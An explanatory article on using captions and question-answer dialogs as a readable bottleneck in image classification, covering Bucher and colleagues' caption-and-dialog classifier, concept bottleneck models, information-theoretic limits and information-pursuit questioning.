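# Captions and question-answer dialogs as a readable bottleneck in image classification

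## What does it mean to put language between an image and a classifier?

Image classification is the task of assigning a picture to one or more categories from a fixed list, such as species of bird. Most image classifiers are neural networks that compute the category from the pixels through many layers of numbers, and a person who inspects those numbers learns little about why a picture received its label. A language bottleneck is a stage in the classifier that represents the image as natural-language text instead. Another model, the text classifier, then predicts the category from that text. The text can be a caption, a short dialog of questions and answers about the picture, or both, as in *Semantic bottleneck for computer vision tasks* (Bucher, Herbin and Jurie, 2018). People who build such systems hope that a reader can check the text, see what the decision is based on, and reject the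 decision if the text is wrong.

### One photograph, three routes to a label

*Visual Dialog* (Das, Kottur and colleagues, 2016) includes a photograph of two people in wheelchairs, one holding a racket. The photograph comes from COCO (Common Objects in Context), a large collection of everyday photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object. If the task is to list which of the 80 appear in the picture, the list should include "person" and "tennis racket".

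An ordinary classifier's early layers reduce an image's pixels to a few thousand numbers (4,096 in Bucher and colleagues' image-only baseline), and its last layer turns these into one score per category. The score for "tennis racket" may be high because of the racket or because of something else in the scene that often appears with rackets. A reader has no practical way to tell which by looking at the 4,096 numbers.

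In a caption bottleneck, a model called a captioner describes an image in words, and a text classifier receives only that description. Das and colleagues give the caption "Two people are in a wheelchair and one is holding a racket." The classifier can get "person" from "people" and "tennis racket" from "racket", and anyone can follow this step. If the image also contains a ball, which the caption doesn't mention, the classifier can predict it only from how often balls and rackets appear together.

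A dialog bottleneck fills such gaps by asking questions about the image. It needs a questioner, which is a model or rule that chooses the next question, and an answerer, which uses the image to answer it. The answerer's task is called visual question answering (VQA). Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) defined it in *VQA* as giving an accurate natural-language answer to a free-form question about an image, and they pointed out that many answers need only a few words. VQA treats each question separately, and the answers need not agree. In Das and colleagues' example, the wheelchair photograph, the answer to how many people are on wheelchairs is "Two", but the answer to how many wheelchairs there are is "One".

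Visual dialog extends the task to several rounds with a shared history. *Machine Intelligence that Understands Visual and Linguistic Information and Interacts with Humans* (2026) contrasts it with captioning, in which communication goes only from the machine to the person. For the wheelchair photograph, the dialog establishes that there are two people on wheelchairs, then that one is male and one female, and then that the woman is holding the racket. The last question, "Which one is holding a racket?", makes sense only because of the earlier rounds. The question about gender didn't help with the 80-category task, and a questioner built for classification would do better to ask about a ball.

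Das and colleagues collected dialogs of this kind from pairs of paid workers. One worker saw only a caption and asked questions to imagine the scene, and the other saw the picture and answered. Each dialog has ten question-answer pairs. Most questions are four to ten words long and the average answer is 2.9 words, so a full dialog has roughly 70 to 130 words, compared with about a dozen for a caption.

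Researchers once trained separate networks for captioning and question answering. Many now use vision-language models, which learn from large collections of images paired with text and can perform several such tasks. Some, like BLIP and its successor BLIP-2, generate text about an image. CLIP, another widely used model, measures how well a given phrase fits an image and doesn't generate text.

Whatever produces the text, it matters a great deal whether the text is all that the final classifier receives. If it is, the system has a strict bottleneck. Any route by which image features reach the final classifier without passing through the text is an image side path. Udo and Koshinaka (2024), in *Reading Is Believing*, tested both arrangements on photographs of disasters, and their formula shows how little separates the two. They average the class probabilities of an image classifier, y(I), and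 of a text classifier, y(T), with a weight w between 0 and 1:

y = (1 − w) · y(I) + w · y(T)

With w = 1, the bottleneck is strict. With any smaller w, the pixels also affect the decision directly through a side path, so someone who reads the caption no longer sees everything that went into the decision. Side paths are tempting because they often raise accuracy, as this one did when the captions were good enough. The captioner and the answerer also receive the image, but they are not side paths because they pass on only text.

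### Explanations written afterwards, and scores for fixed concepts

A system can explain its predictions in sentences without having a language bottleneck. *Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that adds a one-sentence explanation to each bird identification. For example, the explanation for the label "western grebe" mentions the bird's long white neck, pointed yellow beak and red eye. An image classifier first predicts the species. A language model then writes the sentence from the image features and the predicted species, so deleting the sentence would not change the prediction.

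Hendricks and colleagues distinguish introspection, which explains how a model reached its output, from justification, which explains how the visual evidence is compatible with that output. They chose justification because it may be more useful to non-experts. They used a kind of language bottleneck during training. A separate classifier predicted the species from the generated sentence alone, and the language model received a reward when that classifier gave the true species a high probability. The sentence classifier plays no part in identifying the species at test time.

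The effect of a mistake in the text depends on whether the text is written before or after the classification. Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Grounding Visual Explanations*, found that models explaining a classification afterward may mention attributes that are typical of the species but not visible in the photograph. If most cardinals have a black patch on the face, a model can learn to write "black face" for every cardinal without using the image. To catch such errors, the researchers added a second model that scores whether each phrase matches some region of the image. An invented black face in an after-the-fact explanation misleads the reader but doesn't affect the classification. In a strict bottleneck, the classifier uses the invented detail and may get the answer wrong, but the reader can see the faulty evidence.

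A closer relative is the concept bottleneck model, which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) write as f(g(x)) in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. The function g maps an image x to scores for a fixed list of named concepts, and f predicts the class from those scores. For bird species, the list had 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape; for grading arthritis in knee x-rays, it had ten clinical signs, such as bone spurs. The prediction depends on the image only through these scores, so a radiologist who thinks the model has mistaken an artifact for a bone spur can correct that one score and obtain a new grade. Koh and colleagues also explain that if f received the image as well as the concepts, changing a concept could still change the prediction, but nobody could test the concept in isolation, because the image would still contribute directly.

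A concept bottleneck model, however, scores every image on the same list of concepts instead of writing text about it. It would give the wheelchair photograph a score for "racket" if "racket" were on the list, but otherwise it could not record one. A caption or a dialog can mention anything the vocabulary allows, including relations such as who holds what. But a concept score always refers to a specific concept on the list, while a word missing from a caption might mean that the thing is absent or that the captioner did not mention it.

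The names of systems can mislead on this point. In *Language in a Bottle*, Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues prompt a large language model to describe what each class looks like, select distinctive and varied phrases, and score every image against them. The phrases describe classes, not individual images. Two photographs of black-throated sparrows receive the same phrases with different scores, so this is a concept bottleneck model with an automatically written list of concepts.

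### How much can the text hold?

Information theory helps distinguish how much information the text could carry from how much it does carry. Let X be the image, T the text and Y the correct label. The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, before seeing the image or text, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains once the image is known. Their difference, the mutual information I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), measures how much the image reveals about the label.

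In a strict bottleneck the text comes from the image alone, perhaps with some random sampling of words that has nothing to do with the label. The three variables then form a chain, Y–X–T: given the image, the text adds nothing further about the label. (A caption by a photographer who knew the answer would break the chain.) It follows that

I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;Y),

a result known as the data processing inequality. *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* (2020) applies it to representations of any kind computed from an input. The size of the loss follows from the chain rule for mutual information, which in this case gives

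I(X;Y) = I(T;Y) + I(X;Y|T).

The last term is the information the image adds about the label once the text is known. When it is zero, I(T;Y) = I(X;Y), and the text is sufficient for the label.

Sufficiency is a weaker requirement than it sounds. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) points out that a copy of the input is always sufficient. A text listing the colour of every pixel would therefore be sufficient, but no one could use it. If the image fully determines the label, the correct label alone would also be sufficient.

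The inequality implies that an ideal reader with unlimited computation can never classify a caption more accurately than the image it came from, but it doesn't imply this for real classifiers. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an encrypted message. It has the same mutual information with a label as the plain message does, but any real reader will predict the label far better from the plain one. They therefore define a quantity that depends on which prediction models are available, and processing can increase it. Their other example is turning pixels into useful features, and captioning fits the same description. Udo and Koshinaka report such a case on a test with seven disaster types, where their best text classifier reached 85.09 percent accuracy and their best image classifier 84.22 percent. The margin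 is small, and the captioner had already learned from a great many other images. The result doesn't contradict the inequality, because the text held no new information about the label, only some of the existing information in a form that was easier to use.

One might still suspect that a sentence is simply too short to stand in for a picture. For classification the arithmetic points the other way. Take a text of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 30,000. There are 30,000^20 such texts, so one of them can carry at most

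20 × log₂ 30,000 ≈ 20 × 14.87 ≈ 297 bits.

Naming one of 1,000 classes takes at most log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits, which a single token could carry. The COCO task, with 80 separate yes-or-no labels, needs at most 80 bits, or six tokens. Readable English uses only a small part of the possible sequences, so a real caption carries far fewer than 297 bits, but 4 percent of that capacity would be enough for the 1,000-class task.

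Text can therefore carry enough information to identify a class, provided the writer includes the right facts. Choosing among 200 bird species takes at most 7.6 bits, and Hendricks and colleagues had human-written sentences describing each photograph in some detail. Their sentence classifier nevertheless named the right species only 22 percent of the time, while the image classifier that supplied their features was right 84 percent of the time. The sentence classifier was a small network, which may explain part of the gap. Hendricks and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that a sentence like "This is a white bird with grey wings" correctly describes several species. Similarly, a large bird in the water with a white neck and a black back could be a western grebe or a Laysan albatross. The grebe's red eye distinguishes it, but a describer with no reason to care about eyes will leave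 that out.

What a caption includes depends heavily on the instructions given to the describer. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *Microsoft COCO Captions*, told the workers who wrote captions for COCO to describe all the important parts of the scene, leave out unimportant details, and use at least eight words. Nobody told them what the captions would be used to decide. People nearly always mention an elephant when there is one, but they use "bright" inconsistently. The guidelines of *ImageInWords* (2024) call for much more detail, enough for a listener with closed eyes to picture the image vividly. For machine captioners, the instructions are in the prompt. The one in *Caption First, VQA Second* (2026) requires text, objects and spatial relations, and for screenshots of web pages it excludes menu bars and footers unless they are the main content. A classifier that needed information from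 an excluded footer would not find it in even a long caption.

Udo and Koshinaka show the effect on a single photograph of a storm at sea, whose correct label is "hurricane". Their image classifier returned "not disaster". BLIP captioned the photograph "an oil rig in the middle of the ocean on a foggy day", and the text classifier reasonably returned "not disaster" as well. BLIP-2 generated "a large wave is crashing over the ocean", and the text classifier returned "hurricane". BLIP's caption is longer, at thirteen words to eight, but it mentions the rig and not the wave.

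### Three demands on the text

A language bottleneck has to meet three demands at once, though they can conflict. The text should contain enough information to classify the image, the decision should depend on what the words mean, and people should be able to use the text to understand or correct the decision.

Text that makes a classifier more accurate can be harder to read. The 85.09 percent accuracy came with text from CLIP Interrogator, while BLIP-2's ordinary sentences gave 78.11 percent. CLIP Interrogator starts with a BLIP caption and appends phrases from a list of about 100,000 words and phrases, using CLIP to pick those that match the image. For the storm picture, it produced more than a dozen phrases, most of them variations on rough seas. For other pictures, it added irrelevant phrases such as "movie poster". Udo and Koshinaka remark that its output is not meant for human readers.

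A strict bottleneck also doesn't guarantee that the prediction depends on what the text means. Bucher and colleagues write that their prediction "causally relies" on the semantic representation, and in a strict bottleneck the prediction does have to rely on the text. But it may rely on the text only as a string of symbols. If training rewards a captioner only for helping the classifier, the captioner could mark hurricanes with an arbitrary word, and 297 bits are more than enough for such a code. This is a form of leakage, meaning that class information passes through the bottleneck by some route other than the ordinary meaning of the words. An explanation is faithful when it states what the prediction depended on, so a caption that hides a code is not faithful, even though the classifier received nothing else.

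A text can be easy to understand without being useful. If the caption "a photo of a hurricane" is correct, it contains enough information for the text classifier to label the image, and anyone can read it. But a person who wanted to know why the system chose "hurricane" would find only the label, because the captioner had already made the decision from the pixels.

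## How did the first caption-and-dialog classifier work?

Bucher and colleagues built a system that writes a one-sentence caption for a photograph, generates ten questions about it and answers them. It then predicts which of COCO's 80 kinds of object are in the photograph, using only the caption and the ten question-answer pairs. Bucher's doctoral thesis, *Apprentissage et exploitation de représentations sémantiques pour la classification et la recherche* (2018), illustrates the system with a photograph of a tennis player. The caption is "a man that is on a tennis court with a racquet", which leaves out the ball. The third question is "can you see the ball?", and the answer is "yes it's in his hand". The predicted labels are person, sports ball and tennis racket.

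### Was it the first?

Two slightly older systems come close. The older one, described in *Learning Cooperative Visual Dialog Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Das, Kottur and colleagues, 2017), plays a guessing game. A questioner receives a caption of an image it cannot see and asks questions of an answerer that can see the image. After ten rounds, the questioner has to pick the image out of a pool. Training used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and receives a numerical reward for good ones. The reward depended on how closely the questioner could predict the image's features after each round. Batra and Parikh (2017), in *Visual reasoning and dialog*, report that the trained questioner stopped imitating human questions and began asking ones the answerer could answer better.

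A caption and a dialog were therefore already the only link between an image and a decision in 2017, but the task was to identify which image the answerer had seen rather than to assign an image to a category. Bucher and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance, but say that their system differs in using separate networks to generate questions and to encode the finished text, and in performing other tasks.

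The second system uses no dialog. *Tell-and-Answer* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2018) answered questions about images by first turning each image into a caption and probabilities for 256 common words. A second network received these and the question, but not the image, and chose among 3,000 possible answers, which is a kind of classification with answers as the classes. In the version that used only the caption, accuracy was 89.81 percent when the caption and the question shared most of their words and 52.79 percent when they shared few or none. Some of that gap may come from easier questions, but one would also expect a gap because the captioner doesn't know the question.

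Neither system classifies images from a caption and a dialog together, so the 2018 system is the most likely of the three to be the first caption-and-dialog classifier, though an obscure earlier one is hard to rule out.

Bucher had also tried a cruder version himself. He took the 10,000 most common question-answer pairs from a VQA dataset and had a VQA model score how well each pair fitted an image. He then trained a classifier on those scores. This is closer to a concept bottleneck model than to a dialog, since every image gets the same list of pairs. It also produces too many scores for a person to read when checking a prediction. The later system replaced the scores with a caption and ten pairs chosen for each image.

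### From a photograph to text and back to numbers

The system's four parts (captioner, answerer, questioner and encoder) all work with vectors (lists) of 512 numbers. For an image, the network VGG-19 produces 4,096 numbers, and a small trainable layer reduces them to 512. VGG-19 had already learned to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and its weights stay fixed. For text, the system uses a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a sentence word by word and updates an internal memory each time. The memory after the last word is the vector for the sentence. Other LSTMs start from a vector and generate one word at a time until they produce a full stop.

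The captioner, the simplest part, computes the image vector and generates a sentence from it, always choosing the most likely next word. This is faster than comparing many candidate sentences, and Bucher and colleagues accept that it sometimes produces ungrammatical captions, such as "a person and a dog are walking next sheep".

The answerer has to combine the image, the current question and the earlier part of the dialog. Let v(I) be the image vector, v(Qₖ) the vector for the k-th question and hₖ the history. The answer is

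Aₖ = decode( v(I) ⊙ v(Qₖ) ⊙ hₖ ),

where ⊙ multiplies vectors entry by entry, so that (2, 0.5) ⊙ (3, 4) = (6, 2). The history hₖ is the average of the vectors for the earlier questions and answers. An average does not record the order of the dialog, and by the tenth question each earlier pair makes up only a ninth of it. Bucher and colleagues tried joining the vectors end to end and running a further LSTM over them, but neither gave a clear improvement.

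The questioner is another LSTM, but it takes in a whole question-answer pair at each step instead of a word. Its memory yₖ starts from the image and the caption c combined:

y₀ = v(I) ⊙ v(c)
yₖ = LSTM( yₖ₋₁, [Qₖ, Aₖ] )
Qₖ₊₁ = decode( yₖ )

Each new question therefore depends on the image, the caption and the dialog so far. Access to the image lets the questioner ask about things the caption missed. For one street scene, the caption is "a car on a street with trees", and the third question is "can you see stop sign?" The answer is yes, and "stop sign" is one of the correct labels.

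Because the questioner has access to the image, its questions can also carry information about what the image shows. If it mentions stop signs mainly when the image features suggest one, the question is evidence for a stop sign before the answerer replies. This could not happen in the 2017 guessing game, where the questioner had only text.

The encoder is the part that makes this a strict bottleneck. It runs through the same ten pairs with an LSTM of its own, but its memory starts from the caption alone:

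y₀ = v(c)
yₖ = LSTM( yₖ₋₁, [Qₖ, Aₖ] )

After the tenth pair, a final layer turns the encoder's memory into a score for each of the 80 labels. The encoder and this layer together form the text classifier. The 512 numbers in the memory come entirely from words that a person can read, although the numbers themselves are no easier to understand than the ones that describe the image.

In one failure from the thesis, the caption is "a man is standing in front of a elephant". The dialog includes the question "are their trunks in the air?" and later, apparently confusing "trunk" with "truck", the fourth question asked is "what color is the truck?" The answerer replied "brown", and the classifier predicted the labels person, elephant and truck. The wrong label, truck, probably came from the fourth question, so a reader can find the likely cause of the error in the dialog.

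### Training in two phases

In the first phase, the captioner and the answerer learn separately from human examples. Training adjusts their weights to make each word that a person wrote more likely. The answerer learns from the dialogs that Das and colleagues collected, which cover 120,000 COCO images by Batra and Parikh's count. Bucher and colleagues call the captioner and the answerer "oracles" because the rest of the system uses them as outside sources of knowledge.

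In the second phase, the questioner and the encoder learn together, each with its own loss (the quantity that training minimizes). The questioner's loss measures how much its questions differ from the ones people asked about the same image. The encoder's loss measures how wrong the predicted labels are. Once the questioner stops improving at imitation, Bucher and colleagues drop its loss and continue with the label loss alone, so the questioner learns to ask questions that help the classifier, whether or not a person would have asked them.

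This last step fits the questions to the task, but the paper describes it in the least detail. Improving a question requires knowing how a small change in the questioner's weights would change the label loss. Training computes this by passing derivatives, called gradients, backwards through the network. This fails at the point where the questioner outputs a word. Suppose it gives "dog" a probability of 0.6 and "cat" 0.4, and always outputs the likelier word. Changing the probabilities to 0.59 and 0.41 still produces "dog", so the loss doesn't change and the gradient is zero.

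Researchers have several ways around this, including the reinforcement learning used in the guessing game. Bucher and colleagues write that the questioner and the encoder train "end to end", but they don't say how gradients pass through the generated words. They mention reinforcement learning only as a possible fix for repeated questions. Some training signal evidently reached the questioner, because systems trained for different tasks generated noticeably different questions. But without knowing the method, nobody can rebuild the system exactly or tell whether the encoder received actual words or a blend of likely words during training.

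Bucher and colleagues first present the oracles as independent of the main task, but later mention, among the experimental settings, that they fine-tuned both oracles (trained them further) on each task. If the label loss also shaped the captions and answers, no part of the text was trained only to match human wording. Bucher and colleagues don't say what, if anything, kept the oracles close to ordinary English during fine-tuning.

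Training on the label loss alone risks text collapse, in which generated text decays into repetition or nonsense. The published dialogs remain readable but are repetitive. For the photograph with the sheep, the last three questions are all "do you see people?", and the answer is yes each time. For a living room whose correct labels are bowl, chair, couch, potted plant and vase, the ten questions include "any people?" three times and "is it sunny?" twice, and none is about a bowl, a plant or a vase.

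### Classification results

Bucher and colleagues measured classification by mean average precision (mAP). For each of the 80 categories, the system ranks the test images by their score for that category. Average precision is high when the images that contain the object rank first. mAP is the mean over all categories, and a perfect score is 100. They trained the system on the dialog collection's standard training images and tested it on the validation images because the test set was not public. The thesis adds the result for the 10,000 scored pairs.

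| What the final classifier receives | mAP |
|---|---|
| Image features only | 61.1 |
| Scores for 10,000 fixed question-answer pairs | 52.8 |
| Generated caption | 51.6 |
| Generated dialog, ten pairs | 49.9 |
| Generated caption and dialog | 56.0 |
| Generated caption and dialog, plus image features | 64.2 |
| Human-written caption and dialog | 72.2 |

Adding the dialog to the caption raised the score by 4.4 points, still 5.1 points below the image features. Bucher and colleagues found this encouraging for a representation made of one sentence and ten short exchanges. They ran each experiment only once because repeated runs would have taken too long, and they say the results hardly depended on the starting weights. Even so, the 1.7-point difference between caption and dialog is small enough to treat with some caution.

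Bucher found that accuracy with the caption and dialog combined stopped improving after seven question-answer pairs, which he attributes to the repetitions. The living-room dialog happens to contain seven different questions.

The classifier inferred some of the correct labels from other details in the text. For a photograph captioned "a group of men talking", the dialog established that the men were wearing a suit and that it was raining. The system predicted person, tie and umbrella, although neither the caption nor the dialog mentions a tie or an umbrella. The classifier had learned what usually goes with a suit and rain, so the text supports these two labels only indirectly. Bucher presents the example less exactly, as the dialog finding objects that the caption missed.

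Adding the image features to the text gave 64.2, the best result with machine-generated text and 3.1 points above the image features alone. This addition lets image information reach the classifier without passing through the text. The gain is possible because the captioner and the answerer were trained on human captions and dialogs, which the image-only classifier never received.

The image-only classifier was a single trained layer on top of the frozen VGG-19. Better networks already existed. In the same year, Li and colleagues chose ResNet-152 over VGG because it was more powerful, and they also fine-tuned it on COCO images. The image-only score of 61.1 is therefore a poor guide to what an image classifier could do in 2018, let alone now. It is still useful for comparison within the study, because the captioner and the answerer used the same frozen VGG-19 features. The 5.1-point gap is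 roughly the performance lost by putting those features into words, minus whatever the extra human examples gained back.

### The score with human-written text

Bucher and colleagues got the 72.2 in what they call a sanity check, where they replaced the generated caption and dialog with ones people had written for the same images. They concluded that with good enough oracles, the semantic bottleneck could outperform image features.

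The check shows that a caption and ten question-answer pairs can hold enough information to beat the image features' score of 61.1, and that the encoder can use it. This is despite the human questions not being aimed at the 80 categories, since the people asking them were only trying to imagine a scene. The 16.2-point gap between 56.0 and 72.2 also indicates how much accuracy the system lost through bad captions, questions and answers. That is far more than the 5.1 points separating the system from the image features.

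This comparison tests human eyesight against a frozen VGG-19, so it doesn't establish that text is a better basis for classification than pixels. The COCO labels are names of everyday objects, which people tend to mention in captions. A person who writes "a man holding a tennis racket" has already identified the man and the racket, and the encoder only has to match the words to the labels. A fairer test of the text would use labels that people don't normally mention.

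Some evidence suggests what such a test would find. Agrawal and colleagues asked people questions about an image and gave them a human-written caption in place of the image. They did better than people who had only the question, but significantly worse than people who could see the image. The nouns, verbs and adjectives in the captions also had a different distribution from those in the questions and answers, so captions tend to describe different things from the ones people ask about. Human-written text scored almost 28 points below perfect even on COCO's object names, where captions should do well. Either the writers left objects out or the encoder failed to use what they wrote, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

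### Retrieval, where human captions set the standard

The system did better at a second task, image retrieval, in which it receives one image and has to find others with similar content. For this task Bucher and colleagues trained the encoder on triplets: a query image q, an image d⁺ that should count as similar and an image d⁻ that should count as less similar. With φ for the encoder's output vector, the loss is

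L = max( 0, m − φ(q)·φ(d⁺) + φ(q)·φ(d⁻) ).

The dot product φ(q)·φ(d) is large when the two vectors point the same way. With a margin m of 1, a similar pair scoring 0.9 and a dissimilar pair scoring 0.3 give a loss of 1 − 0.9 + 0.3 = 0.4. The loss is zero only when the similar pair's score exceeds the dissimilar pair's by at least m.

The evaluation score is higher when relevant images appear near the top of the list, and it combines results for different list lengths as an area under the curve. The caption and dialog together reached 79.9. This was 4.8 points above the strongest competitor, a model using image features and the generated caption, which reached 75.1. A model using image features reached 72.7. The 10 percent gain reported in the paper's introduction is over a simpler image baseline, for which the thesis gives a score of 69.7.

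This result is open to objection because of how "relevant" was defined. Two images counted as similar if their human-written captions used similar words, with more weight on rare words. The captioner had learned to imitate captions of this kind, so a system that compares its generated text is close to predicting the relevance labels themselves. Two photographs that look alike also count as dissimilar if two people happened to describe them differently.

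The scores partly support this. The generated caption alone scored 9.5 points below the image features in classification but slightly above them in retrieval, at 73.6. A dialog from an answerer that wasn't fine-tuned for the task scored only 65.7, and fine-tuning raised this to 71.9, still below the image features. The simple image baseline had also trained on triplets chosen by caption similarity, so it had some chance to learn the same standard. The retrieval result is good evidence that the text captures what people write about pictures, which is a narrower claim than that it captures what is in them.

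### How the task changed the questions

The classification and retrieval questioners both began by imitating the same human questions. After fine-tuning for each task, Bucher and colleagues counted how often certain words occurred in the dialogs. The first row covers the names of the 80 object classes.

| Word or topic | Classification | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Object class names | 88% | 78% |
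| "playing" | 19% | 14% |
| "eating" | 39% | 28% |
| "wearing" | 29% | 21% |
| "doing" | 14% | 16% |
| "color" | 42% | 85% |
| "how many" | 39% | 81% |
| Indoors or outdoors | 42% | 54% |
| Day or night | 53% | 79% |

Bucher and colleagues explain the verbs in the classification column by the objects they point to. The answer to "what are they eating?" is likely to name a food, "playing" points to sports equipment, and "wearing" points to items such as ties. These differences are modest, at 5 to 11 points. The differences are larger for retrieval, where colours and counts appear in about twice as many dialogs. Colours and counts help to tell one picture of a dog from another, but are of little use for deciding whether a dog is present.

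The dialogs about the sheep photograph show the same contrast. The classification dialog identifies people, a sheep and a dog, the three correct labels, and then repeats itself. The retrieval dialog adds that the person is female, there are three animals and the dog is black. Bucher notes that retrieval dialogs repeat themselves less, and suggests that retrieval needs more information.

### Editing the text

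Because the encoder receives only text, a person can change the text and run the rest of the system again. Bucher and colleagues demonstrated this with retrieval, in addition to a study in which users looked for wrong predictions. In one example, the caption was "a group of animals grazing on grass next to each other", and the dialog identified the animals as two zebras. They changed the answer "zebras" to "there are horses and cows" and the number from 2 to 3. The system then searched with the edited description, so they didn't need a photograph of cows as a query.

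The caption in this example says only "animals", so it was consistent with the new answers. In a second example from the thesis, the photograph showed people flying kites, and Bucher changed their location from "in a field" to "on the beach". He left the caption unchanged, and it still described them as standing on a "lush green field", so the encoder received two conflicting locations. Bucher and colleagues do not report how often an edit produces the intended change, and they show no edits to the text used for a classification.

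## How are the questions chosen, and how much can the answers carry?

Bucher and colleagues' questioner learned to choose questions first by imitating people and then by reducing the classifier's errors. An older approach calculates how useful each possible question would be, much like good play in the game twenty questions.

*Visual Recognition with Humans in the Loop* (2010), by Branson and colleagues, describes a visual form of the game in which a person looks at a photograph of a bird and answers questions about it, and the machine tries to name the species after as few questions as possible. The person needs good eyes but no knowledge of birds. The machine also runs an image classifier on the photograph, so the system has an image side path. Branson and colleagues tested it on 200 closely related bird species and on a dataset of animals, and allowed for wrong answers. The person's answers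 raised accuracy to a level that Branson and colleagues considered good enough for practical use, and the classifier reduced the number of questions. In *Multiclass Recognition and Part Localization with Humans in the Loop*, Wah, Branson and colleagues also had the person click on parts of the object.

### Asking the most informative question

Information pursuit is a rule for choosing questions that Geman and Jedynak introduced in 1996. Chattopadhyay, Slocum and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable by Design*, used it to build classifiers whose decisions a person can follow. A user writes a list Q of yes-or-no questions, and a neural network answers them from the image. Let q(X) be the answer to question q for image X, and Y the class. After k answers, the rule selects

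qₖ₊₁ = the q in Q with the largest I( q(X) ; Y | the k answers so far ).

This mutual information is the entropy of the class before the new answer, minus the entropy expected to remain after it.

Suppose the answers so far leave four possible classes: zebra with probability 0.4, horse with 0.3, donkey with 0.2 and giraffe with 0.1. The entropy is about 1.85 bits. Suppose also that zebras and giraffes always have patterned coats and that horses and donkeys never do. The question "Is the coat patterned?" then splits the probability evenly. A "yes" leaves zebra at 0.8 and giraffe at 0.2, with an entropy of 0.72 bits. A "no" leaves horse at 0.6 and donkey at 0.4, with 0.97 bits. The average is 0.85 bits, so the question yields 1.85 − 0.85 = 1 bit, the most that a yes-or-no answer can give. The question "Is it a giraffe?" gets a "no" nine times out of ten and yields only

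0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.47 bits.

Information pursuit therefore selects the question about the coat. Chan, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2023) point out in *Variational Information Pursuit with Large Language and Multimodal Models for Interpretable Predictions* that questions naming one class become even less useful as the number of classes grows. With 200 equally likely bird species, "Is it a Blue Jay?" yields less than 0.05 bits.

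The rule looks only one question ahead, so it can take slightly more questions than necessary. Starting with the coat always takes two questions to identify the animal. If any question is allowed, starting with "Is it a zebra?" yields slightly less information (0.97 bits) but takes 1.9 questions on average, because the first answer identifies the animal 40 percent of the time. Finding the best overall strategy is computationally intractable in general, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues use the one-step rule.

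Questioning can stop when one class reaches a probability of at least 1 − ε, where ε is a small number such as 0.01. For images that may stay ambiguous, it can stop when no remaining question is expected to add much information. The 2022 bird experiment used this second criterion with 312 questions about attributes such as belly colour and beak shape. The system asked 14.7 questions on average and named the right species 76.73 percent of the time. Using all 312 answers raised accuracy only to 76.80 percent. A classifier with direct access to the image reached 82.70 percent.

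Separating 200 equally likely species would take about 7.6 to 8.6 perfect yes-or-no questions on average. Real attributes rarely divide the remaining species in half, and the answering network makes mistakes, so 14.7 questions is reasonable. For one photograph of a great crested flycatcher, five answers (including a yellow belly but no yellow throat) left four likely species. A question about a black breast removed two of them, and one about a buff back removed another. After nine questions, the system's confidence reached 99 percent.

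The attribute labels used to train the answering network were noisy, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues followed an earlier practice of taking a majority vote within each species. If more than half of a species' photographs had the label "black wings", every photograph of that species received it. This removes many labelling errors, but it also trains the network to describe the typical member of a species. The network may therefore answer "yes" to black wings because it recognised the species rather than because the wings in this photograph look black.

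### Training a network to choose

To calculate the expected information, a system needs the probability of each answer for each class, given all the earlier answers. Earlier systems, including Branson and colleagues', assumed that the answers were independent once the class was fixed. This is often false, since poor light, for example, can affect every answer about colour. The 2022 system learned a probability model with hidden variables for such shared causes, and estimated the information by repeated random sampling. The sampling was slow, taking about 47 seconds to choose one question on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits where each "question" reveals a small patch of the image.

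In *Variational Information Pursuit for Interpretable Predictions*, Chattopadhyay, Chan and colleagues (2023) replaced the sampling with two neural networks. A questioner g receives the question-answer pairs so far and selects the next question from the list. A classifier f receives the same pairs plus the new one and outputs class probabilities. Both networks are trained to make these probabilities as accurate as possible. With an ideal classifier, the choice of question affects the expected loss only through the entropy that remains after the answer. The entropy before the answer is the same whatever g selects, so the question that leaves the least entropy is also the most informative.

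Training starts with a random number of randomly chosen questions about each image, so that the networks learn to continue from any partial dialog. It then switches to dialogs that the questioner produces. Selecting a question from a list raises the same difficulty with gradients as selecting a word. The 2023 system handles this with a straight-through estimator, which uses the selected question when computing the prediction but treats the selection as a smooth weighting of questions when computing gradients.

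The trained questioner took 0.11 seconds per question on MNIST, about 400 times faster than sampling, and lost little accuracy. Chattopadhyay and colleagues measured the area under the curve of accuracy against number of questions, where a higher value means better accuracy after fewer questions. On the birds, sampling scored 0.736, the trained questioner 0.716, the better of two reinforcement learning methods 0.695 and random questions 0.557. They suggest that reinforcement learning did worse because its reward can arrive only after many questions, while their objective evaluates every question immediately.

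### How much a wrong answer costs

Suppose that each yes-or-no answer is wrong 10 percent of the time, independently of the class and of the other answers. Each answer then carries at most

1 − [ 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) ] ≈ 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

The part in brackets is the uncertainty about whether the answer is correct. Ten answers therefore carry at most 5.3 bits. Identifying one of 100 equally likely classes takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits, so ten answers are not enough, however well the system chooses its questions. Fano's inequality, a standard result, converts the missing 1.3 bits into a minimum error rate of about 12 percent. Reaching 6.6 bits would take at least 13 answers, and more with real questions.

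In the animal example, the same error rate reduces the information from the coat question from 1 bit to 0.53 and from the giraffe question from 0.47 to 0.21. After a "yes" to "Is it a giraffe?", the animal is now only 50 percent likely to be a giraffe, because a correct "yes" for a giraffe (0.1 × 0.9) is as likely as a wrong "yes" for another animal (0.9 × 0.1).

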